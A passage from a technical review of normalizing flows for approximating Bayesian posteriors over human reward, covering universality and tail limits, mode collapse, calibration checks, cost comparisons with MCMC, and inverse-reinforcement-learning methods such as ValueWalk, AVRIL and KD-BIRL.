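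The two methods hardly differed on the language model's beliefs. From 220 pairwise comparisons, the diffusion model estimated the average number of rooms at 6.66 and the flow estimated it at 6.68. The 220 comparisons amount to fewer than 30 per dimension, and Mikkola and colleagues warn that their diffusion method may need careful tuning below about 100. The diffusion model is also slower. Drawing one outcome from it took 0.03 seconds in two dimensions and 1.2 seconds in sixteen, while a flow needs a single pass. Evaluating the diffusion model's density requires solving a differential equation, and the pointwise accuracy of the result is uncertain.

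### From one density to a posterior

The flow's training objective comes from a posterior over log-density functions f, P(f | D) ∝ P(D | f) · P(f), but Mikkola and colleagues keep only its maximum. This discards the posterior's spread, which can be wide. In the two-region example, suppose a learner knows that the density is even within each region but not how much mass A contains. If A wins 19 of 20 comparisons with outcomes in B, the best-fitting share for A is 91%, but with a uniform prior on the share, the 90% posterior interval runs from 73% to 97%.

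The easiest way to get such an interval for a flow would be to train an ensemble of perhaps 20 flows, from different starting weights and on resampled rankings, and compare the utility differences they assign to the same pair of outcomes. With few candidates, however, the flows may agree only because they share an architecture and a prior, so their spread would need to be checked on simulated experts.

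Bayesian inference over the weights φ would be more principled. The likelihood of a ranking is differentiable and contains no intractable Z, so a gradient-based MCMC algorithm could use it. But the number of weights makes this difficult. Each network inside the spline flows has two hidden layers of 128 units, connected by more than 16,000 weights, and the flow stacks six to ten layers. Many weight settings also give the same density, and Mikkola and colleagues found it hard to devise a sensible prior over the weights.

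The functional prior would not fill that gap. It depends on the winners, so the rankings would count twice, in the likelihood and in the prior. Sampling from the combined objective would give intervals that shrink around a biased answer, such as the 77% in the two-region example. A genuine posterior needs a prior chosen before seeing the data, for instance one that favours smooth densities and little mass outside a plausible range. Neither study includes an ensemble or inference over the weights.

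### What a normalized utility rules out

Requiring exp(utility) to integrate to one doesn't restrict which preferences can be represented when outcomes lie in a bounded region and utility is bounded. Normalization then only fixes the additive constant, which doesn't affect choices. On an unbounded range, the requirement excludes common preferences. If someone always prefers more money, their utility has no corresponding density, even with diminishing returns. For example, if their utility is log(1 + x), then exp(utility) is 1 + x, which has an infinite integral. Mikkola and colleagues avoid this by assuming a bounded domain, so the analyst has to choose the bounds.

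Z = 1 also holds only while every outcome is available. If an obstacle blocks some of a robot's trajectories, Z becomes the probability that the flow assigns to the remaining ones, and this probability changes with φ. Learning from demonstrations given with the obstacle present would again involve an integral like the one that double Metropolis-Hastings has to cancel.

The learned density also depends on the scale used to measure outcomes. If a traveller is indifferent between all fares from £1 to £100, constant utility means a uniform density. Measured in pounds, that density has 9% of its mass below £10, but on a logarithmic scale it has 50% there. Mikkola and colleagues show that their choice model keeps its form under such a change of scale if each outcome keeps its utility, without the volume factor that a probability density would need. The traveller's choices therefore do not determine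 how much mass lies below £10. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest generating outputs directly from the learned distribution, which avoids this problem for text because the outcomes are discrete. But a booking program that sampled fares from the traveller's flow would pick one below £10 either 9% or 50% of the time, depending on whether its designer had measured price in pounds or on a logarithmic scale.

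## What limits the accuracy of a flow posterior

None of the studies of travellers, language-model users, computer users or robot teachers compared a flow's posterior over reward with an exact or carefully sampled one. The evidence on how accurate flows are comes from proofs, artificial densities and scientific simulators. It is relevant to human reward only where a reward posterior has the features that make flows inaccurate.

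### What universality guarantees

A family of flows is universal if its members can approximate any density in some broad class as closely as one likes. The proof by Papamakarios and colleagues allows T to be any function of a suitable form, but practical layers are more restricted. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) prove a universality theorem for coupling layers that only shift and scale in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*. The theorem requires the target density to be continuous and positive everywhere, with finite mean and variance.

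Their proof works backwards from the target to the Gaussian base. Each new layer rotates the coordinates, then gives half of them mean 0 and variance 1 for every value of the other half. Once no further layer can lower the forward KL divergence, the remaining distribution must be a standard normal. Running the layers in reverse then turns a standard normal into the target. Earlier proofs needed layers so steep that a computer could not invert them reliably.

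The theorem measures closeness by how much one more layer could still improve the fit. Draxler and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the KL divergence itself goes to zero. They also cannot say how many layers a given accuracy requires. Flows that change volume by the same factor everywhere are not universal, because there are densities they cannot match at any depth. Rodrigues used Sylvester layers for the mean tastes of travellers, and *Universality of parametric Coupling Flows over parametric diffeomorphisms* (2022) describes the universality of these layers as an open question.

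An amortized flow has to be accurate for every input. *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (Song, Pramanik and Datta, 2025) bounds the reverse KL divergence of conditional spline flows for all inputs at once. The result covers a single unknown θ and inputs from a bounded region, and it excludes densities with abrupt changes or very heavy tails. The sufficient number of network parameters includes a factor Aᵈ, where d is the input's dimension and A grows as the tolerated error shrinks. If A is 100, this factor is a million for three dimensions, as in the robot's *Push* task, and 10¹⁶ for eight. This is an upper bound, so real networks may need far fewer parameters.

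Draxler and colleagues assume full knowledge of the target and perfect optimization of each layer, and Song and colleagues bound the error of the best available flow, so neither result covers the error that training adds. Training with the ELBO evaluates the posterior only at points sampled from the flow, and it can produce a flow much worse than the best one.

### Tails no heavier than the base allows

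A function is Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds some fixed number L. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev et al., 2019) proves that a Lipschitz flow cannot turn a light-tailed base, such as a Gaussian, into a heavy-tailed density. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, a standard Cauchy variable exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 314. A flow T with T(0) = 0 and L = 10 produces a value above 100 only when its input z exceeds 10, which has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ if z is standard normal.

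Jaini and colleagues also trained a coupling flow called RealNVP on a heavy-tailed target. On their index of tail weight, the base distribution scored 0.15, the target 0.81, and the trained flow still only 0.15. This result is compatible with universality. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom meets the conditions of the coupling-layer theorem, and deeper flows can match it over an ever wider range, but each flow's tail is still too thin beyond some point.

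Flow matching has the same limitation. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) notes that networks made of linear layers and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz. Following a Lipschitz velocity field for a finite time gives a Lipschitz map.

One remedy is a heavy-tailed base. In *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, Hickling and Prangle (2024) argue that this makes training harder, because extreme base samples produce extreme gradients when they pass through the neural networks. They instead keep the Gaussian base and add a final non-Lipschitz layer with adjustable weights for the upper and lower tails. This worked better than existing methods in their experiments, especially in high dimensions, but they tested variational inference on only one artificial target. According to *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational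 Inference* (2025), heavy-tailed bases also have a drawback when only some coordinates need heavy tails, because layers that mix the coordinates blur the differences between their tails.

A Lipschitz flow with a Gaussian base cannot produce heavy tails, but many reward posteriors don't have them. When a person chooses from a finite list, the likelihood never exceeds 1, so under a Gaussian prior the posterior's tails are no heavier than Gaussian. Heavy tails can arise when the prior has them and the person is very consistent. If someone always picks the cheaper of two options, the likelihood approaches 1 as the weight on price grows, and the posterior keeps the prior's tail on that side. Designers may also add a final layer such as exp(z) just to keep a weight positive, but this layer is not Lipschitz and gives the flow a heavy upper tail.

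### Bridges between separate peaks

A flow's map T is continuous, so it cannot split a Gaussian base into two separate pieces. Suppose the posterior over one reward weight has two equal peaks with an empty gap of width 2 between them. T must send the lower half of the base to one peak and the upper half to the other, so it crosses the gap near z = 0. If its slope is at most L, the crossing takes up an interval of length at least 2/L, which has a probability of at least about 0.8/L. At least about 8% of the samples therefore fall in the gap for L = 10, and 0.8% for L = 100. In two or more dimensions, these samples form a thin bridge between the peaks, which *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) calls a density filament.

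*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the regions holding the probability of the base and target differ in their number of pieces or holes, a flow can approach the target only if its steepest stretching or compression grows without limit. This holds for any training objective, and a similar result covers targets with a little probability between the pieces. But extreme stretching makes a flow hard to invert numerically, so the densities it computes become unreliable. Designers must therefore trade accuracy on separated peaks against numerical stability. For example, *Normalizing Flow Regression for Bayesian Inference with Offline Likelihood Evaluations* caps the shift and scale of each layer to limit the flow's flexibility.

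Cornish and colleagues instead let a random index choose among many invertible functions. This removes the bridge of probability between separate peaks, but the density can no longer be computed exactly. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) finds that flow matching also models disconnected peaks poorly, and recommends networks that output a mixture of simple distributions.

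In reward learning, a sample from the bridge between peaks is a reward that explains the person's behaviour badly. Losing an entire peak is a much more serious error than drawing a few such samples per thousand, which do little harm and can be detected by evaluating their likelihood.

### Why losing a peak costs only 0.69

Let the posterior be p = ½p₁ + ½p₂, where the two peaks p₁ and p₂ do not overlap. If the flow reproduces the first peak perfectly and ignores the second, then q = p₁, and wherever q has any probability, p is exactly half of q. The reverse KL divergence is therefore

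KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(p₁ / ½p₁)] = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The forward KL divergence is infinite because it averages over p, which has mass where q is zero. It becomes finite if the peaks are Gaussians with standard deviation 1 centred at −m and m, because q then has a small but nonzero density at the second peak. In one dimension it is approximately m² − ln 2, or about 24.3 for m = 5, while the reverse divergence remains 0.69.

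If q has to be a single Gaussian, covering one peak gives a lower reverse KL divergence than covering both. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks has a reverse KL divergence of about 3.3 when m = 5, because much of its probability falls in the gap. A flow could do better than either Gaussian by representing both peaks, but training may never find that solution. Once all of the flow's samples come from one peak, the gradient of the ELBO contains no information about the other. *Importance Corrected Neural JKO Sampling* (2024) describes a one-dimensional family of flows in which one setting reproduces the target and another loses a peak, and links the loss of peaks to the non-convexity of the reverse KL divergence.

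Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, show that the distance between peaks can determine whether a flow learns them all. They trained a flow on two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, one with a third of the probability and the other with two thirds. With the centres 5 standard deviations apart, the flow learned both. At 6.2 standard deviations, two clouds began to form during training, but only one remained at the end. The flow was flexible enough to represent two peaks, so the failure came from the optimization.

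*Rényi-Regularized Flow-Based Variational Inference for Bayesian Calibration* (Ngarti, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect against a posterior computed on a fine grid. The simulator squares one of its two parameters, so the data do not determine that parameter's sign and the posterior has two symmetric peaks. In one version a region of substantial probability connects the peaks, and in the other there is almost no probability between them. The table gives averages over eight training runs. Total variation is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

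| | Connected peaks | Separated peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Forward KL | 0.31 | 11.20 |
| Total variation | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Runs with under 5% of the probability on one side | not reported | 7 of 8 |

A flow that reproduces one of two equal peaks perfectly and misses the other has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the target, close to the measured 0.51. Even when the peaks were connected, the flow misplaced about a quarter of the probability, although this was a small flow trained on only ten samples per step.

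Rewards that explain behaviour equally well can produce a posterior with several separate peaks. Giles and Chan's simulated agents acted identically under four different reward functions. If a posterior had a separate, equal peak for each, a flow that kept only one would have a reverse KL divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39. A robot using that flow would be confident in one reward and might act badly in a new environment. Other ambiguities produce a connected ridge, which a flow can follow, as with the rewards and beliefs that make two bean-bag throwers indistinguishable. With a linear reward and a Gaussian prior, the posterior has only one peak.

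### Recovering the missing peak

Neural posterior estimation is less likely to drop a peak because it minimizes the forward KL divergence. Its training data include simulated people with each of the competing rewards, so a flow that gave one of those rewards almost no probability would incur a large penalty. Amortization alone does not help. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) observes that an approximation trained with reverse KL often covers only a few peaks, even when it could represent more.

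Annealing is a common remedy when training with the ELBO. It starts by fitting a flattened posterior, whose density is raised to a power below 1, then gradually increases the power to 1. Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, studied this with mixtures of two Gaussians in 512 dimensions. Ordinary training lost a peak, even when the approximation started wide enough to cover both. Starting from a power of 1/90 and increasing it to 1 over about 500 steps recovered both peaks. Starting too close to 1 left too little time for the two components to separate, while starting much lower required a longer schedule. Fogliani and colleagues report the same pattern for RealNVP flows.

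Annealing would also work with a noisily rational model whose Z(θ) is intractable. Flattening multiplies the whole log posterior by a constant, including the log Z(θ) term, so each step needs no more simulated behaviour than before. The extra computation comes from the additional steps.

Ngarti and colleagues tried a different remedy, penalizing the flow for putting too little probability where the prior has some. With the same flow architecture, the number of runs that nearly lost a peak fell from four to two out of eight, and the forward KL divergence fell from 4.9 to 3.1. But the reverse KL divergence rose from 2.4 to 3.4 and the total variation from 0.55 to 0.62, because the penalty also spread probability to values inconsistent with the data. They chose the penalty's settings from 18 combinations using the same test problem, and with eight runs the improvement could easily be chance.

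### Scores against reference posteriors

*Advances in Black-Box VI* (Agrawal, Sheldon and Domke, 2020) tested variational inference on 30 models from the library of Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics. Combining flows with importance weighting and more careful optimization significantly improved on earlier automatic methods, but this result does not show how much the flows contributed.

For neural posterior estimation, the standard comparison is *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) by Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues. It has ten tasks with reference posteriors and budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulations. One of its main scores is the classifier two-sample test, which trains a classifier to tell the method's samples from reference samples. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier cannot tell them apart, and 100% means it always can. Neural methods generally did better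 than approximate Bayesian computation, and sequential methods used simulations more efficiently. No method was best on every task, and even the best left substantial room for improvement.

The best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + total variation) / 2, so a flow that loses one of two equal peaks scores 75%. Ngarti and colleagues' flow for connected peaks, with a total variation of 0.27, would score about 64%.

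More simulations may not close the remaining gap. Holzschuh and Thuerey (2024), in *Flow Matching for Posterior Inference with Simulator Feedback*, point out that a trained network proposes θ without any check that it reproduces the observation. They first train a flow-matching network, then add a smaller network that corrects the last fifth of each sample's path, using a simulation run at the θ the path is heading towards. On a standard predator-prey model, this gave a larger gain than they could get from more training data alone.

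The method has also been applied to gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity distorts the image of a more distant one. Feedback improved accuracy by 53% and made the results competitive with MCMC, with inference up to 67 times faster. In reward learning, the same correction would require simulating a person several times for every posterior sample, which takes a lot of computation when each simulation involves planning.

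### Approximation, amortization and a wrong model

A flow's posterior for a particular person can be inaccurate because of the approximation and amortization gaps that Moon and colleagues distinguish, or because the model of the person is wrong. The approximation gap includes the effect of poor training, and fitting the flow to that person's data alone does not remove it.

If the likelihood is available, one can measure both the amortization error and the approximation error. One can continue training the amortized flow's output for one person on that person's data with the ELBO, and the rise in the ELBO is the amortization error removed. Comparing the refitted flow with a long MCMC run then shows how much approximation error is left, and may also reveal a peak that the refitted flow is missing.

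Neither a perfect flow nor a perfect sampler would reveal that the model of human choice is wrong. Suppose each person is equally likely to have reward function A or B, and chooses once between two options. The options' rewards differ by 1, and A and B favour different options. People's true rationality is β = 1, but the designer assumes β = 5. The exact posterior, which a perfect flow or sampler would reproduce, then gives 99.3% probability to the reward function that fits the choice, but that function is the person's true one only 73% of the time.

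The designer could reduce this error by simulating more varied people. If half the simulated people have β = 1 and half have β = 5, the stated confidence falls to 86%. Huang and colleagues used this strategy for clinical data by simulating six kinds of agreement and disagreement between an old study and a new one. When outcomes had drifted between the studies, their network's bias was up to five times smaller than the best classical method's, and its false positive rate stayed close to the intended level. The strategy protects only against the kinds of mismatch the designer thought to simulate.

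If the designer's model is wrong, the amortization error can also increase, because real behaviour may fall outside the range of the simulations the flow was trained on. A sampler would still converge to the posterior that the model implies.

### Checks and their blind spots

Simulation-based calibration tests whether an inference method agrees with its own model. It has four steps.

1. Draw a true θ from the prior and simulate behaviour D.
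2. Draw, say, 99 samples from the flow's posterior for D.
3. For each coordinate, count how many samples lie below the true value.
4. Repeat for many simulated people and plot the counts.

If the flow matches the exact posterior, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Too many counts near both 0 and 99 mean the flow's posterior is too narrow, and too many in the middle mean it is too wide. The repetitions are fast only with an amortized flow.

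Expected coverage tests all coordinates together. For each simulated person, one finds the smallest region that contains 90% of the flow's probability and checks whether the true θ lies inside. This is easy with a flow because the true θ is inside if fewer than 90% of the flow's samples have a higher density than it does. Over many simulated people, the proportion inside should be 90%. With only 100 people, the standard error of that proportion is 3 percentage points.

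Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2022) applied this test in *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?*. Every method they examined could produce overconfident posteriors, including neural posterior estimation, its sequential version and approximate Bayesian computation. Neural posterior estimation uses forward KL, which favours broad approximations when averaged over unlimited simulations. With a limited number, a flexible flow can raise its training score by concentrating on the values of θ in the training set. Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors of several separately trained networks was more reliable. Where the networks disagree, the average is wider than a typical network's posterior.

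Both tests average over simulated people, so opposite errors can cancel. If the 90% regions contain the truth 80% of the time for half the people and 100% of the time for the other half, the expected coverage is still 90%.

Importance weights test the posterior for one real person. For samples θᵢ from the flow, one computes

ωᵢ = P(D | θᵢ) · P(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ)

If the flow is exact, all the weights are equal. Otherwise, (Σωᵢ)² / Σωᵢ² estimates how many exact posterior samples the set is equivalent to. In the example where the bridge holds 8% of the probability and the flow is otherwise accurate, 1,000 flow samples would be equivalent to about 920 exact ones. A few huge weights suggest that the flow's tails are too thin. For whole trajectories, however, each weight contains Z(θᵢ), which one would have to estimate first.

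The next table shows how these checks respond to three faults, including the posterior collapse that affected language-model users. "Passes" means the check misses the fault.

| Check | One of two equal peaks missing | Flow returns the prior | Wrong model of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration | Half the counts pile up at the ends | Passes | Passes |
| Expected coverage of 90% regions | 45% | Passes | Passes |
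| Classifier against reference samples | Up to 75% accuracy | Accuracy above 50% | Passes |
| Importance weights | Passes | Uneven weights | Passes |

Importance weights do not reveal the lost peak, because the flow never proposes a θ there and the weights over the remaining peak are all equal. Predicting more of the person's behaviour in the same setting would not reveal it either if the rewards at the two peaks predict the same actions.

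None of these checks can detect a wrong model, because the simulations, the reference samples and the weights all rely on it. A direct test of the model and the flow together requires data from real people whose reward is known, such as Hoegerman and Losey's user study, in which ten people taught a robot assigned rewards. One could fit a flow to each of the study's 90 sets of corrections and count how often the flow's 90% region contains the assigned θ. The standard error would be about 3 percentage points if the cases were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because each person contributed nine.

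## When a flow is preferable to sampling, and when it is not

Even an accurate flow is worth training only if it takes less computation than a sampler or gives an answer sooner. Whether it does depends on the likelihood, the number of people, the time allowed per answer and how often the task changes. The table compares MCMC with the two ways of training a flow.

| | MCMC | Flow, ELBO | Flow, neural posterior estimation |
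|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Likelihood up to a constant | Likelihood and its gradient in θ | Simulator |
| Where the computation goes | Each person | Each person, unless amortized | Training, before the first person |
| Intractable Z(θ) | Simulated behaviour at every step, as in double Metropolis-Hastings | Simulated behaviour at every step | Simulated behaviour for the training set |
| New prior | Run again | Fit again | Retrain, or reweight the samples |
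| Result with unlimited computing time | Exact posterior | Best flow in the family, if training finds it | Best flow on average over simulated people, if training finds it |

MCMC slows down as the number of reward parameters in θ grows, but *A normalizing flow approach for the inference of star cluster properties* (2025), an astronomy paper, reports no known formal results on how the compute that flows need grows with dimension. A designer has to measure this effect for the task at hand.

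### The break-even point

Suppose that training a flow takes time T, after which each posterior takes time f, and that MCMC takes time m per posterior. The flow saves time overall after

N = T / (m − f)

posteriors. If training takes 10 hours, MCMC takes 5 minutes per person and the flow is nearly instant, N is 600 / 5 = 120 people. If someone also spends a minute checking each of the flow's posteriors, N rises to 150.

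N is the number of posteriors, and one person may require several. A program that uses its uncertainty to choose the next question must compute a new posterior after every answer. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran MCMC from scratch at each step. With 30 questions per person, the flow in the example would break even after four people.

Response time matters as well as total computing time. A robot that has to ask its next question within a second cannot wait five minutes for sampling, so it may need a flow even if it has only one owner. Kobiela and Gutmann (2026), in *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design*, make this argument for laboratories where delays between experiments are expensive. Before any data arrive, they train flows and a network that returns a good action for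 any given parameters, so a recommendation is available as soon as an experiment ends. They tested this on synthetic biology, not human reward.

If the answers can wait until tomorrow, MCMC can run for 120 people in parallel on 120 processors and finish in five minutes. The total computation is the same as for the flow, but nobody has to design or debug a network.

A flow that needs no separate training phase can save time even on a single data set. In the mixed logit experiments, fitting the amortized network to one large data set was faster than Gibbs sampling.

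### When the prior or the task changes

To change the prior, the analyst can rerun a sampler with the new one. A network trained by neural posterior estimation has learned the old prior from its training set. If the change is small, the analyst can keep the network and weight each sample by the ratio of the new prior to the old one.

Suppose a flow was trained with a standard normal prior on a reward weight, and it returns a normal posterior with standard deviation 0.5. If the prior's mean is then changed from 0 to 1, 1,000 reweighted samples are worth about 780 independent samples from the new posterior. If the mean is changed to 3, they are worth about 105, because few of the old samples lie where the new posterior density is high. If the new prior allows values the old one excluded, the flow has to be retrained.

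Changes to the task usually matter more. When an obstacle moves, MCMC needs only the new layout, whereas a flow not trained on similar layouts needs new simulations and more training. If a company redesigns its robot's task after every 100 users, the flow in the example takes 10 hours per version, while MCMC takes a little over 8. The flow would remain slower unless the company could shorten retraining, perhaps by starting from the old network's weights.

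A flow can also be designed for a particular amount of data per person. Kobiela and Gutmann train a separate flow for each round of experiments, up to a number of rounds fixed in advance. Their flows can be used in a new laboratory if the simulator and the training prior cover its conditions, but adding a round beyond that number would require another flow.

### When every likelihood requires planning

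The closest evidence on human reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning with simulated demonstrators. Here the likelihood of an action depends on its Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward that follows if the person takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Computing Q from the rewards θ requires solving a planning problem. PolicyWalk, the original sampler for this setting, solves one for every proposed θ, while neural posterior estimation solves one for every simulated person. If a sampler needs 5,000 proposals per person and a flow needs 100,000 simulated people, the flow takes less total computing time once there are more than 20 people to analyze. This holds however long each planning problem takes, provided that planning dominates the computing time of both methods.

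Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove planning from the sampler by reversing the calculation. Finding Q from the rewards is hard, but finding the rewards from Q takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state s′. If an action has a Q-value of 10, the best Q-value in the next state is 8 and γ = 0.9, the immediate reward must be 10 − 7.2 = 2.8.

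The ValueWalk method proposes a complete set of Q-values and computes the rewards they imply. It evaluates the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards. Because the prior is a density over rewards, converting it to a density over Q-values requires a Jacobian determinant, as in a flow's change of variables. The calculation is differentiable, which allows gradient-based MCMC.

The next table shows how many seconds each sampler took per effectively independent sample on three square gridworlds. The middle row is PolicyWalk with gradient-based proposals.

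| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, 1,000 samples for the largest gridworld take 68 hours with PolicyWalk, 5 hours with gradients and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. A flow that took 10 hours to train would make up for its training time with the first person if the alternative were PolicyWalk, the second if it were the gradient version, and only the 47th if it were ValueWalk. Comparing a flow with an outdated sampler can make the flow look far more useful than it is. Neural posterior estimation cannot easily use ValueWalk's shortcut, because its simulator starts from rewards drawn from the prior and must compute how a person with those rewards would behave.

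### AVRIL: minutes instead of hours

Chan and van der Schaar avoid planning with variational inference. Their method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), trains two networks together. One returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the reward in each state, and the other returns a single estimate of every Q-value. Training maximizes the sum of three terms: the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions under the Q-values, the negative KL divergence from the Gaussian to the prior, and

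λ · log q(Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′))

summed over the demonstrated steps, where q is the Gaussian and λ sets how closely the two networks must agree. Chan and van der Schaar put the speed-up over MCMC at roughly the number of samples MCMC would need, since AVRIL has no planning problem to solve inside its training loop.

The ValueWalk paper compares its sampling method with AVRIL on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes, while ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours. Both came close to the demonstrator's performance with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer. On the landing task, when given the fewest demonstrations, AVRIL assigned the demonstrator's held-out actions a typical probability of about 1 in 20,000, whereas random guessing among the four actions would give 1 in 4.

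Bajgar and colleagues (2026) compared AVRIL and their own variational method, which puts a correlated Gaussian on the Q-values, against 5,000 ValueWalk samples. The distance in the table is the Wasserstein distance to the ValueWalk posterior. The policy score is 0 for random behaviour and 100 for optimal behaviour under the true reward.

| Average over 100 gridworlds | ValueWalk | Correlated Gaussian | AVRIL |
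|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Policy score, using the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

AVRIL's policies did worse than random behaviour here, even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned λ in its favour on separate gridworlds. Its posterior depends heavily on λ. In a gridworld with nine states, AVRIL essentially returned the prior at λ = 0.1, while at λ = 0.5 its standard deviation fell to almost zero in eight states. At λ = 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where the sampled posterior's was between 40 and 64.

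The Gaussian shape cannot be the main reason for these errors, because the correlated Gaussian did nearly as well as MCMC. AVRIL ties the rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values, which removes most of the uncertainty. Chan and van der Schaar note that a more expressive distribution could replace their Gaussian, but a flow used this way would still be tied to the same estimate.

A flow might be more useful as a replacement for the correlated Gaussian. In small gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues found that reward posteriors were often skewed and that their method did worse than MCMC in the tails. If the transition probabilities are known and the states are finite, the equation that turns Q-values into rewards is invertible. It could be the final layer of a flow, with the determinant that ValueWalk already uses. Such a flow would produce rewards and their exact densities without planning,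 and every term in its ELBO would be computable. With thousands of states, the determinant would require much more computation.

### Learning the likelihood from known rewards

Kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning avoids planning in another way. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that earlier tasks provide demonstrations from experts whose rewards are known, for instance because a doctor's notes state the goal of a treatment. From these m examples (sⱼ, aⱼ, θⱼ), they estimate the likelihood as

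P̂(s, a | θ) = Σ K(s, a; sⱼ, aⱼ) · K′(θ, θⱼ) / Σ K′(θ, θⱼ)

The kernels K and K′ are Gaussians that are large when their two arguments are close. The estimate is high if experts with rewards near θ often took actions like a in states like s. Gradient-based MCMC then samples the posterior. Mandyam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and training rewards that cover the space well enough, the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the expert's behaviour.

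The smallest test by Mandyam and colleagues shows why coverage matters. On a board with four squares, the training rewards were (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the true reward of the new task was (0, 0, 0, 1). With two training rewards and Gaussian kernels, the formula depends on θ only through the difference between its first two numbers. The demonstrations therefore provide no information about the last two squares through this likelihood. Yet Mandyam and colleagues report posteriors concentrated near the truth on all four squares, so part of that precision must come from the prior or something else.

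A harder test simulated the treatment of sepsis. A neural network condensed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features, and four training tasks had known weights on those features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated actions, the kernel method's posterior samples led to policies that lost about as much reward as AVRIL's or less. This comparison does not isolate the effect of using sampling instead of variational inference, because the kernel method also had the demonstrations from the training tasks. A version of AVRIL with a prior based on the training rewards had more variable results.

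Kernel estimates get worse as θ gains dimensions. With 25 unknown rewards on a five-by-five board, the method found the best square but assigned wrong rewards to others, so Mandyam and colleagues estimated a few feature weights instead for larger problems. They point out that any suitable conditional density estimator could replace the kernels. A conditional flow would be a natural candidate, and training it would be neural likelihood estimation with demonstrations instead of simulations.

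None of the comparisons between PolicyWalk, ValueWalk, AVRIL, the correlated Gaussian and the kernel method tests a flow. A limited search of preprints found no study that compares a flow's posterior with long MCMC runs on human reward data. The gridworlds would be a good place to start, since ValueWalk can produce reference samples there in minutes.

### Combining flows with sampling

A designer does not have to choose one method exclusively. If the likelihood is available, importance weights can correct a flow's samples as well as test them. With the weights ωᵢ from the previous section, the posterior average of any quantity g(θ) is approximately

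Σ ωᵢ · g(θᵢ) / Σ ωᵢ

Correcting a flow with importance weights takes one likelihood evaluation per sample, and the evaluations can all run in parallel. The correction works best with few reward parameters. Suppose the exact posterior is Gaussian and the flow's standard deviation is 20% too large in every direction. With three parameters, 1,000 weighted samples are about as informative as 860 independent samples from the posterior; with 100 parameters, they are about as informative as seven. A flow that is too narrow is more dangerous. If its standard deviation is less than 71% of the correct one, the weights have infinite variance and a few samples can dominate the average.

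A flow can also propose moves for MCMC. At each step, the sampler draws θ′ from the flow, wherever the chain currently is, and accepts it with probability

min{1, ω(θ′) / ω(θ)}

The chain then converges to the exact posterior as long as the flow gives some probability to every region where the posterior has any. How quickly it converges depends on the flow. If most weights are near 1 and the chain reaches a point with weight 50, it will stay there for about 50 steps. If the flow has missed one of the posterior's peaks, the chain may not reach it in any realistic time.

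Combining a flow's long jumps with ordinary small steps makes the sampler less dependent on the flow. *Efficient Bayesian Sampling Using Normalizing Flows to Assist Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2021) reports that adding a flow's jumps significantly improved mixing. If the flow keeps training on the chain's output, its proposals depend on the chain's history, and the usual proof of convergence no longer applies. *Adaptation of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Sampler with Normalizing Flow Proposals* (2021) studies when the chain still converges under such training.

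Papamakarios and colleagues describe a third combination, in which the sampler moves through the base variable z instead of θ. If T has straightened out a curved ridge, the distribution over z is close to a round Gaussian and the sampler can take larger steps. A flow fitted with the ELBO supplies both the map T and a starting point.

*Empirical evaluation of normalizing flows in Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Nabergoj and Štrumbelj, 2024) compares many flow-based MCMC samplers with classic MCMC. When gradients of the posterior were unavailable, flow-based samplers outperformed classic MCMC with off-the-shelf flow designs. When gradients were available, they did so only if the design suited the problem and received minor tuning. The best all-round choice was a contractive residual flow, in which each layer adds a correction to its input that is small enough to keep the layer invertible. The comparison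 covers flows in general and does not address human reward.

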